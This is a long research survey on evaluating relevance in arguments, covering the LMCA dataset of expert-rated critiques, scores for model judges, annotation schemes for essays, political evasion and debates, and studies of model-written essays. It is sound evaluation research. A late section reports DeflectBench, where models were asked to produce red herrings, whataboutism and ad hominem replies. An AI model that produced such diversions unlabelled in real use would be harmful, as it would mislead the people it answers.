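Actual ratings of another critique in the dataset follow this pattern. The position praises approval voting for letting people vote honestly without thinking about strategy. The critique describes a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If C has no chance and B might beat A, the voter does best to vote for A alone, which requires thinking about strategy. Cooper gave this critique a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while Lukas Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Although their ratings differ on both scales, the products of centrality and strength are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35.

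The researchers therefore score models only on the product of centrality and strength, and do not try to settle disagreements about either one separately. They kept both scales because thinking about the two questions helped them rate, and because some critiques are unambiguous.

The paper's most important finding for measuring relevance is that raters with a long rubric, plenty of time and considerable expertise still could not produce a relevance score that they trusted on its own. The product is more reliable, but it does not distinguish between two faults that need different remedies. A critic whose product is 0.1 may need a different objection, or may have the right objection but need to support it better.

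The LSAT, the American law-school admission test, suggests a partial solution. Cooper and colleagues note that it includes questions about which statement, if true, would refute an argument, and that these are in effect yes-or-no questions about centrality. The candidate assumes the statement is true, so does not have to judge its strength. Raters could likewise accept everything in a critique and estimate how much it would damage the position.

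Accepting a critique's claims when rating its centrality would give consistent scores, but critics could easily exploit this. Suppose a critique says that approval voting fails a certain criterion and that the criterion is extremely important. A rater who accepted both claims would have to call the critique central. The claim about importance connects the failure to the case against approval voting, so raters should check it. They could take for granted only that approval voting fails the criterion, and judge for themselves how much this matters. The critique would then count as peripheral but strong.

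### Turning the ratings into a score

Cooper and colleagues use two measures of a model judge's error. The first is the *weighted pairwise ranking error*, which compares critiques of the same position using only their overall scores. If the model puts two critiques in the same order as the human rater, the loss is 0. If it reverses them, the loss is the difference between the two human scores, and if it rates them equally, the loss is half that difference. When a human gives two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, the loss for reversing them is only 0.02, which is sensible because such a small difference may be noise. The researchers average the losses over all pairs for a position, then over all positions.

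The *custom weighted loss* covers the other scales too. In the formula below, each term in bars is the absolute difference between the model's score and the human's:

loss = 0.5 × |overall| + 0.2 × |centrality × strength| + 0.1 × |clarity| + 0.1 × |correctness| + 0.05 × |dead weight| + 0.05 × |single issue|

If the human rater gave the critique a clarity score below 0.5, the loss uses only the overall and clarity scores, each weighted 0.5. A rater who can't tell what a critique means can't reliably judge its other qualities.

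The failed critique about Aunt Dahlia shows how the formula works. Claude Opus 4, a model Anthropic released in 2025, accepted the claim that the premise about her belief contains an "ought". It gave the critique 0.9 for strength, 1 for correctness and 0.9 overall, while Cooper had given 0 for all three. They agreed on the other scales. The loss is 0.5 × 0.9 for the overall score, 0.2 × 0.9 for the product and 0.1 × 1 for correctness, for a total of 0.73.

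Mistakes about relevance add much less to the loss. If half of a critique is filler and the model detects none of it, the dead-weight term adds only 0.025. The loss may also rise through the overall score, since raters take extraneous material into account there, but nobody could tell from the total that filler was the cause. Confusing a misdirected critique with a badly argued one adds nothing to the loss if the product and the other scores are right.

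The two measures can rank models differently because a model's general tendency to be too generous or too harsh doesn't affect its ranking error but strongly affects other measures. The average overall score in the dataset is a little over 0.3, and only a few of the best models had a lower mean squared error than a judge that gave every critique this average.

### How far the raters agreed

Three of the other raters each scored more than a hundred critiques that Cooper had also scored. The table shows their custom weighted loss against Cooper's first ratings, along with the loss of the paper's best model, GPT-5, on the same critiques.

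| Rater | Critiques in common | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The experts agreed with Cooper more than GPT-5 did, but not by much. They were colleagues working from a shared rubric, so outside philosophers might agree less.

For a closer check, four people rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions, and two more rated some of them. All worked independently at first, then discussed their ratings for seven to eight hours over two meetings, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. The raters' average distance from the final group average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's distance was 0.169. The later human figures are somewhat biased in the raters' favor, because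 the final average came from the same people who had just talked to each other.

Double-checking helped, as did discussion. Cooper double-checked most of these ratings before seeing anyone else's, and this alone reduced Cooper's distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Cooper could consult the best models' judgements while doing so, but they seemed to add little. Careful rereading may therefore improve expert ratings with less effort than a long meeting.

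Large disagreements arose most often because raters interpreted the texts differently or had different views of how much detail a refutation needs. Raters sometimes disagreed on substance. They also often misjudged what proportion of a critique's claims were true, but these errors were easy to correct. They closely agreed on the strength of one critique despite opposite views on whether its conclusion was right, which supports the assumption that people can judge an argument without first settling the question.

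Raters' interpretations of a position particularly affected their ratings of centrality. One position was a blog post by Oesterheld about *anthropics*, the study of how to reason about one's own place in the world. Raters could not agree whether the claim that anthropics still matters to people with certain pragmatist views was the post's conclusion or only one of several. One critique attacked a pragmatist principle from the start of the post, and how central that critique was depended on which interpretation was right. The raters could have avoided this dispute by agreeing on the main conclusion in advance.

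Some model-written critiques were hard to rate for a different reason. They made a correct point, apparently by accident, then explained it in a way that suggested the model had not understood it. Raters had to decide how much credit the correct point deserved. Cooper and colleagues suggest choosing positions that need a more detailed critique, because a generous reader is more likely to read a simple, obvious point into vague text than a sophisticated one.

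Only three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was about interpretation. The second concerned the position that lack of money does not restrict freedom, because only active interference by other people can. The critique argues that someone born without legs and someone whose government removed their legs at birth are equally unfree to walk, and raters differed on how compelling this comparison was. The third concerned a proposal to move households, by force if necessary, until every district matched the country's ethnic proportions. The critique appeals to people's right to choose where they live, and raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing this would already have taken that right into account.

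In the published scores, all four raters gave both the comparison about legs and the objection to forced moves a centrality of 1. Their strength scores varied, from 0.30 to 0.83 for the comparison and from 0.20 to 0.70 for the objection. Two examples are not much evidence, but they suggest that experts can easily agree about relevance when a critique's target is clear. The ambiguous cases are probably those where the critic doesn't state the target.

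### How the models compared

The paper scores several dozen models from 2025 and earlier. The table gives a selection, and lower figures are better on both measures.

| Judge | Ranking error | Custom weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 | 0.433 |
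| Random ratings | 0.173 | not given |

More capable models were generally better judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked critiques better than GPT-4o but had a slightly higher weighted loss, so the choice between them might depend on whether an evaluator needs a pass mark or only needs to find the best critique. Extra reasoning before the answer made little difference. It reduced the ranking error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 and increased that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, does not carry over to arguments of this kind.

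Later models have improved on these figures. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which is mainly about a judge fine-tuned on the dataset, reports a ranking error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.100 for the much smaller Qwen 3.6-27B. Both results come from a small evaluation, so the comparison with the 2025 figures is only approximate.

The August 2026 release uses a different score, on which higher is better. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85, because human ratings are noisy.

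LMCA makes up 60% of their *Conceptual Reasoning Index*. The other two components, at 20% each, test whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent and whether it can answer questions about decision theory. A perfect model could score about 100 on both of these but only about 85 on LMCA, so the ceiling for the whole index is roughly 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100). On 10 August 2026, the highest index score was 73.6 ± 2.1, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which implies an LMCA score of at least 56 even if the model was perfect on everything else. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to reach the LMCA ceiling about a year later.

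A high LMCA score would not show that a model can recognise irrelevance. The correlation uses only the overall rating, so centrality and dead weight affect it only through that rating. Two judges could get the same score even if one reliably noticed misdirected arguments and the other was better at spotting false claims. The researchers have published no separate model scores for centrality or dead weight. They could easily calculate one for dead weight, since the ratings exist, but a centrality score would be meaningful only for critiques with an unambiguous target.

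Outside researchers have begun to use the dataset to check for side effects of training. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid large gambles and tested whether this changed their judgement of arguments. They used 763 human-written critiques of 287 positions, and 747 of the critiques had complete ratings. Before training, the custom weighted loss was 0.355 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.318 for Gemma-4-31B. Training for risk aversion made no measurable difference, but training the models to adopt an unrelated persona raised the losses to 0.378 and 0.347. The original prompt for all seven scales is not public, so Dhoot and colleagues wrote their own, and their losses are not comparable with the 2025 figures.

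The dataset can also be used to grade arguments that models write. A researcher can have one model write a new critique of a position, then have a second model score it using the rubric and the existing rated critiques. Cooper and colleagues report that this method produces fairly accurate ratings, and they hope to add it to the index. The second model can identify the issue from the position and see from the rated examples how experts rated other critiques of the same text. A free-standing answer to a question like the official's comes with no position or rated critiques, so the evaluator would first have to write down the issue and collect some expert ratings.

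## Annotation schemes for argument quality, essays and evasive answers

LMCA's raters knew their subjects well and spent several minutes on each critique. Computational linguists usually ask annotators for quicker judgements, chosen from a short list of labels or scores. They have used such lists for single arguments, student essays, politicians' answers, turns in a debate and questions about somebody else's argument.

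Most of these projects report agreement between annotators as *kappa* (κ), which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two annotators agree on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, is also 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it can treat a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement.

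### Relevance to the conclusion and to the issue

In 2017, Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues surveyed argumentation theory and set out fifteen dimensions on which an annotator can rate an argument. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) calls this the most commonly adopted taxonomy in the field. Two of the dimensions concern relevance. An argument has *local relevance* if its premises count for or against its own conclusion, and *global relevance* if it contributes to resolving the issue. These closely match ICAR's internal and external relevance.

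Shorter versions of the second definition can change its meaning. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), which tested models as annotators on all fifteen dimensions, summarises global relevance as "helps arrive at agreement". An offer to try the congestion charge for six months might bring a divided council to agreement without providing any information about whether road deaths will fall. Annotators who follow the short wording could still rate that offer highly. Lumer raised this difficulty about treating agreement as the goal of argument.

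Three of the taxonomy's designers rated a set of posts from 1 to 3 on every dimension, and their agreement was modest even though they knew the scheme well. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) reports alphas from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, so the alphas for both kinds of relevance fall within that range.

Later projects have often stopped scoring relevance separately. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) presents a corpus of 5,285 arguments, which annotators scored only for overall quality and its three main components: cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness. Relevance became one of the questions that guided those scores, so a low score for reasonableness could mean that the argument was irrelevant or that it ignored the other side's objections. Simplifying further does not seem to help. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument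 Quality Assessment* (2020) cites a project that asked crowd workers which arguments they would recommend to a friend for a speech, and their agreement was only 0.12.

*What Pulls the Strings?* (2025) reports much better agreement. Two coders applied the taxonomy to online discussions of software usability and reached an average κ of 0.77. They discussed their disagreements and refined their codebook. The issue is probably also clearer in a thread about one fault in one program. But the average covers all the finer dimensions, so agreement on relevance alone could be higher or lower.

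### Essays and their prompts

*Modeling Prompt Adherence in Student Essays* (Isaac Persing and Vincent Ng, 2014) scores how well student essays address their prompts. Annotators rated 830 essays from 1 to 4 in half-point steps. A 4 meant the essay fully addressed the prompt and consistently stayed on topic, and a 1 meant it did not address the prompt at all or was completely off topic.

Two annotators gave the same essay the same score only 38% of the time, though their scores were within one point of each other 89% of the time. The correlation between their scores was 0.24. Persing and Ng's best system correlated at 0.36 with the human scores, compared with 0.23 for a simpler baseline.

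The scale combines two judgements: whether an essay stays on topic and whether it addresses the prompt's main claim. One prompt was the claim that most university degrees are theoretical and don't prepare students for the real world, and are therefore of very little value. A student could stay on topic by showing at length that degrees are theoretical, yet never discuss their value. It is unclear from the scale how much lower that essay should score.

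Automatically detecting off-topic essays is usually easier. In 2006, Derrick Higgins and colleagues published a method that compares an essay's vocabulary with its own prompt and with other prompts, and flags the essay if it matches the others better. This can catch a student who submits the wrong essay, but not one who writes only about theoretical degrees, because that essay shares plenty of vocabulary with its prompt. Testing model graders on essays paired with the wrong prompts has the same limitation, however capable the grader.

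### Answers that evade the question

Interviews with politicians contain thousands of replies to explicit questions. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes CLARITY, a competition to build systems that classify such replies. The main dataset, first published in 2024, covers 287 interviews with four US presidents. Interviewers often ask several things at once, so the researchers had ChatGPT split these questions and match each part with the relevant part of the answer. Annotators checked the results against the transcripts and gave each pair one of nine labels, grouped into three levels of clarity.

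| Level | Labels |
|---|---|
| Clear reply | *Explicit*: gives the information in the form requested |
| Ambivalent | *Implicit*: conveys the information without stating it<br>*General*: is less specific than the question requires<br>*Partial*: gives only part of the answer<br>*Dodging*: ignores the question<br>*Deflection*: takes up the subject but moves to a different point |
| Clear non-reply | *Declining to answer*, *claiming ignorance* or *asking for clarification* |

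*SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports annotator agreement of 0.64 for the three levels and 0.48 for the nine labels. The annotators almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply (κ = 0.97), but κ fell to between 0.65 and 0.71 when one of the two levels was "ambivalent". *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes one of the competing systems, reports that the system's main errors were also between ambivalent answers and clear replies.

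The competition scored systems by *macro-F1*. For each label, F1 combines *precision* (the share of the system's uses of the label that were right) with *recall* (the share of the true cases it found), and macro-F1 is the average over all labels. The winning team reached 0.89 on the three levels, far above the best baseline of 0.68. On the nine labels it scored 0.68, no better than the baseline, and the second-placed team scored 0.61. The scoring was somewhat lenient because a prediction counted as correct if it matched any annotator's label.

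The winning team predicted which of the nine labels applied to each answer, then looked up the clarity level for that label. Several other leading teams did the same. Predicting how an answer avoids the question therefore seems to help a model detect whether it does, even though the model often misidentifies the method of evasion.

*PolERo* (Ștefan and Nisioi, 2026), a Romanian replication, applied the same labels to 3,574 exchanges with five of the country's presidents. Three trained annotators independently labelled a test set of 296 exchanges. Their agreement was 0.84 on the three levels and 0.68 on the nine labels. It was perfect for requests for clarification and 0.86 for explicit answers, but only 0.36 for deflection, the lowest of any label. The deflection estimate is rough because the test set contains few deflections.

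Deflection is the label closest to arguing for a different conclusion. In Ștefan and Nisioi's example, an interviewer asks whether forests are a matter of national security. The president replies that they are a matter of national spirit, and is therefore confident of improving things. The answer looks like a direct reply and discusses forests and their importance to the nation, but it never says whether they are a matter of national security. An annotator could also reasonably read it as an implicit "no".

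The best models did about as well on the Romanian data as the best systems in the English competition did on the nine labels, with a macro-F1 of 0.68. Weaker models can label too many answers as deflections instead of too few. When Ștefan and Nisioi gave Llama 3.3 70B a few examples of each label, it classified 79.5% of the English test answers as deflections.

The labels also depend on what the annotator knows. Suppose an interviewer asks whether the Federal Reserve made the right decision, and the interviewee replies that Ben Bernanke is doing a great job. This looks like a dodge to anyone who doesn't know Bernanke was the Fed's chairman. Walton's test has the same difficulty with unstated premises.

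A more basic limit is that the scheme checks whether a response gives an answer, not whether it gives an argument. Adding "Yes" at the top of the constructed answer on the congestion charge would be enough for it to be labelled "explicit".

### Replies in a debate

*Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the Touché lab, a yearly series of tasks on argumentation systems. Each system had to oppose a simulated user in debates of up to five turns, using arguments retrieved from a database. Human experts judged every system turn in a random subset of 20 debates. Their four yes-or-no criteria came from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation, which concern quantity, quality, relation and manner.

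*Relation*, Grice's name for relevance, here required a reply to be coherent with the conversation and to take a stance contrary to the user's. A "no" can therefore mean that the reply did not fit the conversation or that it argued for the wrong side. Kiesel and colleagues give no figure for agreement between the experts.

Teams also submitted automatic judges, and the best of these scored an F1 of 0.90 on relation. A judge that always answers "yes" scored 0.87, because about 78% of the replies met the criterion. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 93 of every 100 replies, and that about 76 of those were acceptable. It therefore rejected only about 5 of the 22 that failed.

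A judge built on a small Llama model rejected about 13 of those 22. It also wrongly rejected about 20 of the 78 acceptable replies, which lowered its F1 to 0.81. Someone looking for irrelevant replies might still prefer it, perhaps as a first filter before human review. The competition's F1 score doesn't show this tradeoff because it doesn't directly count correct rejections of bad replies. Evaluators of relevance should instead report how many bad replies and how many good replies a judge rejects.

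*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) gives an example from its reanalysis of the results. The simulated user argued that the Earth is a spheroid and cited photographs from space. The system had to disagree, even if that meant defending an absurd position. It replied that photographs alone might not be enough, but that navigation and the stars also show the Earth to be a spheroid. The experts failed this reply on all four criteria because it argued the user's side, but all six model judges passed it on all four.

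The reply was accurate and entirely on topic, but it argued for the wrong conclusion. Six judges agreed, which made the mistake look no less convincing. More generally, Miyaguchi and Johnston found that agreement among the models did not reliably correspond to the official labels. *Overview of Touché 2026* (2026) lists four tasks for that year. They do not include the debating task, though one of the new ones is on detecting fallacies.

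### Questions that do not challenge the argument

Another competition asked models to write critical questions, the kind that expose a weak point in an argument. Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*, used 220 passages from real debates. Journalists who specialise in detecting misinformation labelled an average of about 22 questions per passage:

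- *Useful*: the answer could challenge one of the arguments in the passage.
- *Unhelpful*: the question is valid but unlikely to challenge any of them.
- *Invalid*: the question cannot challenge any of them, for example because it is unrelated to the passage, introduces new concepts, or is so general that it would suit any text.

In one passage, a speaker says that a certain form of capitalism was not generating enough surplus, so money did not flow into industry. A useful question is whether something else could explain where the money went. An unhelpful question is how the speaker defines "the developed world", and an invalid one is whether the argument supports socialist policies. The last question is on a related subject, but no answer to it would weaken the speaker's explanation.

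In the test set, 43% of the questions were labelled useful, 31% unhelpful and 26% invalid. The invalid label covers faulty reasoning and simple comprehension questions as well as irrelevant ones, and the labels do not record which reason applied, so the 26% is not a rate of irrelevance. Calvo Figueras and colleagues do not report agreement on the labels in their overview.

Each system submitted three questions per passage. The winning system used GPT-4o to write eight questions and choose three. Of its questions, 67.6% were judged useful, compared with 52.9% for the better baseline. Several teams found that their automatic classifiers labelled too many questions useful, much as the Touché judges accepted too many replies.

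Systems also sometimes questioned the wrong speaker's argument. In one passage, the moderator of a presidential debate accuses Donald Trump of making false claims for years. Many systems wrote questions that challenged Trump, as the moderator had, although the task was to challenge the moderator. One team fixed this by removing speakers' names and extracting the main points before writing questions, but it finished last overall.

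The first stage of scoring was sensitive mainly to subject matter. A program gave each new question the label of the most similar question that the journalists had already rated, and people judged only those without a close match. "Will lighter traffic reduce deaths here?" and "Will lighter traffic reduce noise here?" might look similar to the program, but only the first challenges a forecast about deaths. The program also failed to recognize many good questions, since the winner had a score of only 50.0 before people judged its unmatched questions.

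### One question or a whole text

Annotators agree more about whether a politician answered a single question than about how well an essay addresses its prompt. The explicit question alone can't explain this, because the tasks differ in other ways. Interview annotators chose from three levels rather than the seven scores used for essays, and many interview answers are easy to classify, such as a plain refusal.

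The Romanian interview project discarded multi-part questions instead of splitting them, and its annotators agreed more often than those of the English dataset. But the two datasets had different annotators, and 55% of the Romanian replies were clear, against about 31% of the English ones, so the higher agreement may have other causes. In the English dataset, human agreement was almost the same for single-part and multi-part questions, although models did noticeably better on the single-part ones. Single-part questions may therefore help models more than they help people.

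These schemes have mostly not been tested on long arguments. Ștefan and Nisioi's annotators took an average of 69 seconds per item, which is far too little time to read a three-thousand-word argument. The essay scores cover longer texts, but they give a single number for the whole essay and so can't show which passages missed the question. None of these schemes has annotators rate how each passage of a long argument bears on the issue.

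### Whether annotators would notice a changed conclusion

The constructed answer, which recommends the charge instead of forecasting deaths, makes the difference between the schemes easier to see.

| Label or score | Agreement between annotators | Likely verdict on the constructed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Local relevance | Alpha between 0.26 and 0.51 | Fairly good, because paragraphs A to C support the recommendation |
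| Global relevance | Alpha between 0.26 and 0.51 | Poor if the issue is the forecast, good if it is the charge in general |
| Prompt adherence | Correlation of 0.24 | Middling, because the answer stays on topic |
| Evasion labels | κ of 0.48 (English) and 0.68 (Romanian) | Deflection, or implicit if the annotator takes the recommendation as a "yes" |
| Relation in a debate | Not reported | A pass if the user had said the charge would not save lives, because the answer sounds opposed |

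The table has no row for critical questions because they are not answers, but annotators using the scheme would probably catch the same fault in a question. For example, "Will the revenue pay for enough buses?" does little to challenge a forecast about deaths within three years.

Global relevance and the evasion labels can both catch the substitution if the annotator judges the response against the official's exact question. Global relevance is especially likely to miss it when an annotation project describes its issues as broad topics, such as "congestion charges". The evasion labels avoid that problem because annotators see the question beside every answer, but they don't measure the quality of the support.

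An evaluator could combine the two ideas by having annotators first mark whether the text answers T (the claim that the charge will reduce road deaths within three years) with "yes", "no" or "neither". They would then rate the local relevance of each passage to T, whatever conclusion the text reaches. The constructed answer would get "neither" at the first step. If a model added "Yes" at the top, the answer would pass that step, but the relevance ratings for the paragraphs below would stay the same.

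## How models depart from the question in long arguments

Annotators could use that two-step scheme to estimate how often models miss the question, but no published study appears to have applied anything like it to a large sample of model-written arguments. The closest evidence comes from research with other aims, such as measuring how varied model essays are or whether models will write fallacies when asked. Results from prompts that request a diversion need to be interpreted separately from results from ordinary questions, because they show only what a model can and will do when asked, not what it usually does.

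### Essays on public debates

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared essays by people and by models on the same questions. They collected 1,039 human essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times* (median length about 350 words) and 448 from 61 forums in the *Boston Review* (about 1,150 words). Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote 23,381 essays. In the basic condition, a model received only the question and instructions, including one to engage directly with the specific issue. In the other conditions, the researchers asked for a deliberately varied set of essays, or for an essay defending one human contributor's main argument.

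The main finding is that different models make the same arguments. In the *Times* debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments in the basic condition. This is weak evidence about relevance, since five models could all give the same excellent answer. The models also usually took a side. On the 97 questions with two clear sides, a model judge labelled 9.4% of their essays neutral or noncommittal, compared with 7.2% of the human ones. Models therefore seem to rarely avoid taking a side in short essays when the prompt asks for direct engagement.

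Kim, Chang and colleagues also had a Gemini model label the role of each paragraph, such as thesis, support, rebuttal, concession or proposal. They calculated how often a paragraph with one role was followed by a paragraph with another.

| Step between paragraphs | *Times*, human | *Times*, model | *Boston Review*, human | *Boston Review*, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support to support | 50.5% | 36.0% | 54.5% | 29.7% |
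| Support to proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 17.7% |
| Rebuttal to rebuttal | 21.2% | 10.9% | 32.4% | 52.0% |
| Rebuttal to proposal | 18.2% | 36.1% | 10.5% | 13.8% |

Each figure is the share of paragraphs with a given role that were followed by a paragraph with a particular role. In the *Times* debates, for example, a proposal followed 12.3% of supporting paragraphs written by people and 29.4% of those written by models. In both publications, models moved from supporting reasons to proposals sooner than people did. Models sustained a rebuttal less often than people in the *Times* debates but more often in the *Boston Review*, so the result for rebuttals does not generalise.

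An essay that moves quickly to a proposal may still be addressing the question. If the question is whether sports should allow doping, "allow it under medical supervision" is both a proposal and an answer. The labels also record a paragraph's role in the essay but not which claim it supports. In the constructed answer on the congestion charge, paragraphs A to C would probably count as support and E as a proposal. If someone replaced A to C with crash data from a similar city, evidence about speeds and evidence about timing, the labels would stay the same.

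The labels are also noisy. Two researchers independently labelled 83 paragraphs and chose exactly the same roles for 54.2% of them (κ = 0.49). The Gemini model matched their agreed labels on 51.3% (κ = 0.44). Exact matches are harder because a paragraph can have several roles. Random errors would tend to hide a difference between people and models, but a systematic error, such as mistaking a model's firm conclusions for proposals, could make one appear where none exists.

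One debate shows how a recommendation can take the place of an answer. The *Times* asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. The representative essays from all five models argued that Americans should keep the habits that prevent disease and stop pursuing total sterility. This advice implies a "yes", but it gives a reader who doubts that the obsession exists no evidence of it.

People did this as well. Two of the nine human contributors made much the same argument as the models. A third traced the obsession to nineteenth-century social changes and advertising, which also takes the obsession for granted, and a fourth discussed religious purification rituals. Some of the variety in the human essays may therefore come from contributors answering a related question instead of the one asked. A study of relevance would need to score the human essays as strictly as the models'.

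The supporting arguments give a better hint of a problem. Models relied more on general claims, such as "research indicates" followed by a broad finding, while people more often named a case or a specific remedy. Model-written essays on opposite sides sometimes used the same support. In the doping debate, an essay in favour said that drug testing benefits wealthy athletes and nations, who can afford to hide what they take. An essay against said that legal doping would benefit wealthy nations, which have better drugs. Both points could be true. Settling whether legal doping would be fairer requires comparing the two kinds of inequality, and neither point gives any evidence for that.

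### Which arguments an answer includes

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, took a fixed list of arguments from an existing dataset. The dataset covers 28 contested topics and contains 243 *key points*, which are a professional debater's summaries of the main considerations on each side. Eight models each answered a neutral question on every topic, such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?", five times under each of six length conditions. Five conditions set limits from 50 to 1,000 words, and the sixth set no limit. Excluding refusals, this produced 6,645 answers.

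Claude Haiku 4.5 then classified each answer by whether it asserted a key point, raised it only to dismiss it, or left it out. Its labels agreed with those of two human annotators (κ = 0.90 and 0.89) slightly more than the annotators' labels agreed with each other (κ = 0.85).

*Coverage* is the share of a topic's key points that an answer asserts. It rose with the word limit, but no model averaged more than 58.4%, even when allowed 1,000 words. Models differed in coverage mostly because their answers differed in length. With the 1,000-word limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 881 words and Grok 4 averaged 280, and the gap in coverage largely disappeared among answers of similar length. All eight models favoured socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments, both in which arguments they included and in how much space they gave them. This preference affects balance, but an unbalanced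 answer can still consist entirely of relevant points.

An answer that departs from the question can even score higher on coverage than one that addresses it. Suppose a debater lists ten key points on whether a city should adopt a congestion charge, including lighter traffic, money for buses and fewer road deaths. The constructed answer asserts the points about traffic and buses, so its coverage is 20%. A careful forecast of road deaths might assert only the point about deaths and score 10%, although it is the answer the official needs. High coverage is useful to someone who asked for an overview of the debate, but scoring by coverage penalises answers to narrower questions.

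The measure also excludes arguments that an answer refutes. If an answer raises the claim that executions deter crime and then shows that the evidence is poor, it has addressed a central point in the debate, but the judge would mark the point as dismissed and it would not count towards coverage. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan report dismissals separately because they are measuring emphasis, and they state that they do not assess whether the emphasised arguments are sound.

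They also sorted the sentences by function. Between 63.0% and 69.3% of each model's words were in sentences that advanced an argument. Another 10.2% to 23.0% were in sentences that gave a judgement or recommendation, and 12.4% to 23.2% were in *structural* sentences, such as transitions, signals of balance and neutral explanation. Structural sentences can be useful, since an explanation may define a term that the reader needs. A sentence that advances an argument may also support the wrong conclusion.

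Digressions are most likely to be among the words that the judge tagged as "off-taxonomy" because they were part of an argument for something missing from the list. The researchers excluded these words when they measured how much space each key point received. Some may be irrelevant, and others may belong to good arguments that the debater overlooked. Annotators would have to read them to determine which ones address the question.

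### Diversions on request

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) tests whether models will follow instructions to avoid addressing a claim. It covers three tactics: *whataboutism*, which points to someone else's wrongdoing; *ad hominem*, which attacks the person making the claim; and the *red herring*, which here means any irrelevant or loosely related topic. For example, a red herring in reply to the claim that Argentina won the 2022 World Cup is that the bigger question is whether Qatar should have hosted the tournament.

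Kanke combined 80 claims with 15 prompts. Twenty claims were true, twenty were widely accepted opinions, twenty were contested and twenty were false. The prompts used seven framings, including a plain request, a political campaign, a debate coach teaching students to recognise manipulation, and an open wish to manipulate an opponent. Four models answered each combination five times, which gave 23,990 usable responses. Two model judges scored the responses without being shown which model or prompt had produced them.

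| Model | Refused | Named the fallacy while producing it | Produced it with no label or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3% | 51.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 33.0% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3% | 19.3% | 79.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1% | 31.4% | 68.9% |

The framing affected refusals far more than the claim did. GPT-5.5 refused every explicit request that mentioned a political campaign, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 85.2% of them, but no model refused more than 0.6% of the debate coach's requests. The average refusal rate per claim ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3%. Under the coach framing, models nearly always named the fallacy, so a student would have known what the example was meant to illustrate.

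Two prompts asked the models to reply without engaging with the claim but did not name a tactic. DeepSeek V4 Pro responded with a red herring 98.2% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 53.6% of the time and refused nearly all the other requests. Changing the subject therefore seems to be the easiest way for these models to avoid a claim, though the red herring category also includes most evasions other than personal attacks and accusations of hypocrisy.

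The judges agreed less on whether a red herring was present (0.68) than on the other tactics, including refusals (0.97), ad hominem (0.87) and whataboutism (0.84). No human annotators checked the labels. A red herring is harder to recognise in an argument about whether the United States should abolish the Electoral College than in one about whether Argentina won a tournament, because a remark about the difficulty of amending the constitution could be a diversion or a practical objection.

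Grok 4.3 was instructed to produce fallacies and did so in 99.9% of its responses. This figure does not measure how often Grok changes the subject when a user wants an answer. The responses were also short, averaging 65 tokens (word fragments) for Grok, so they do not show what happens over several pages. They could still be useful for testing graders once people had confirmed which ones avoid the claim.

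### Sources that do not support the point

Courts provide some evidence from real use, because judges and opposing lawyers check the authorities a filing cites. A citation can be genuine and on the right subject without supporting the writer's point. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. One federal rule sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but its next part allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer that cites the 30-day limit would pass a check that the rule exists and is on topic, but would be wrong for this person. Taranukhin and Shwartz tested their labels on 18 answers they wrote themselves, so their results do not show how common the fault is.

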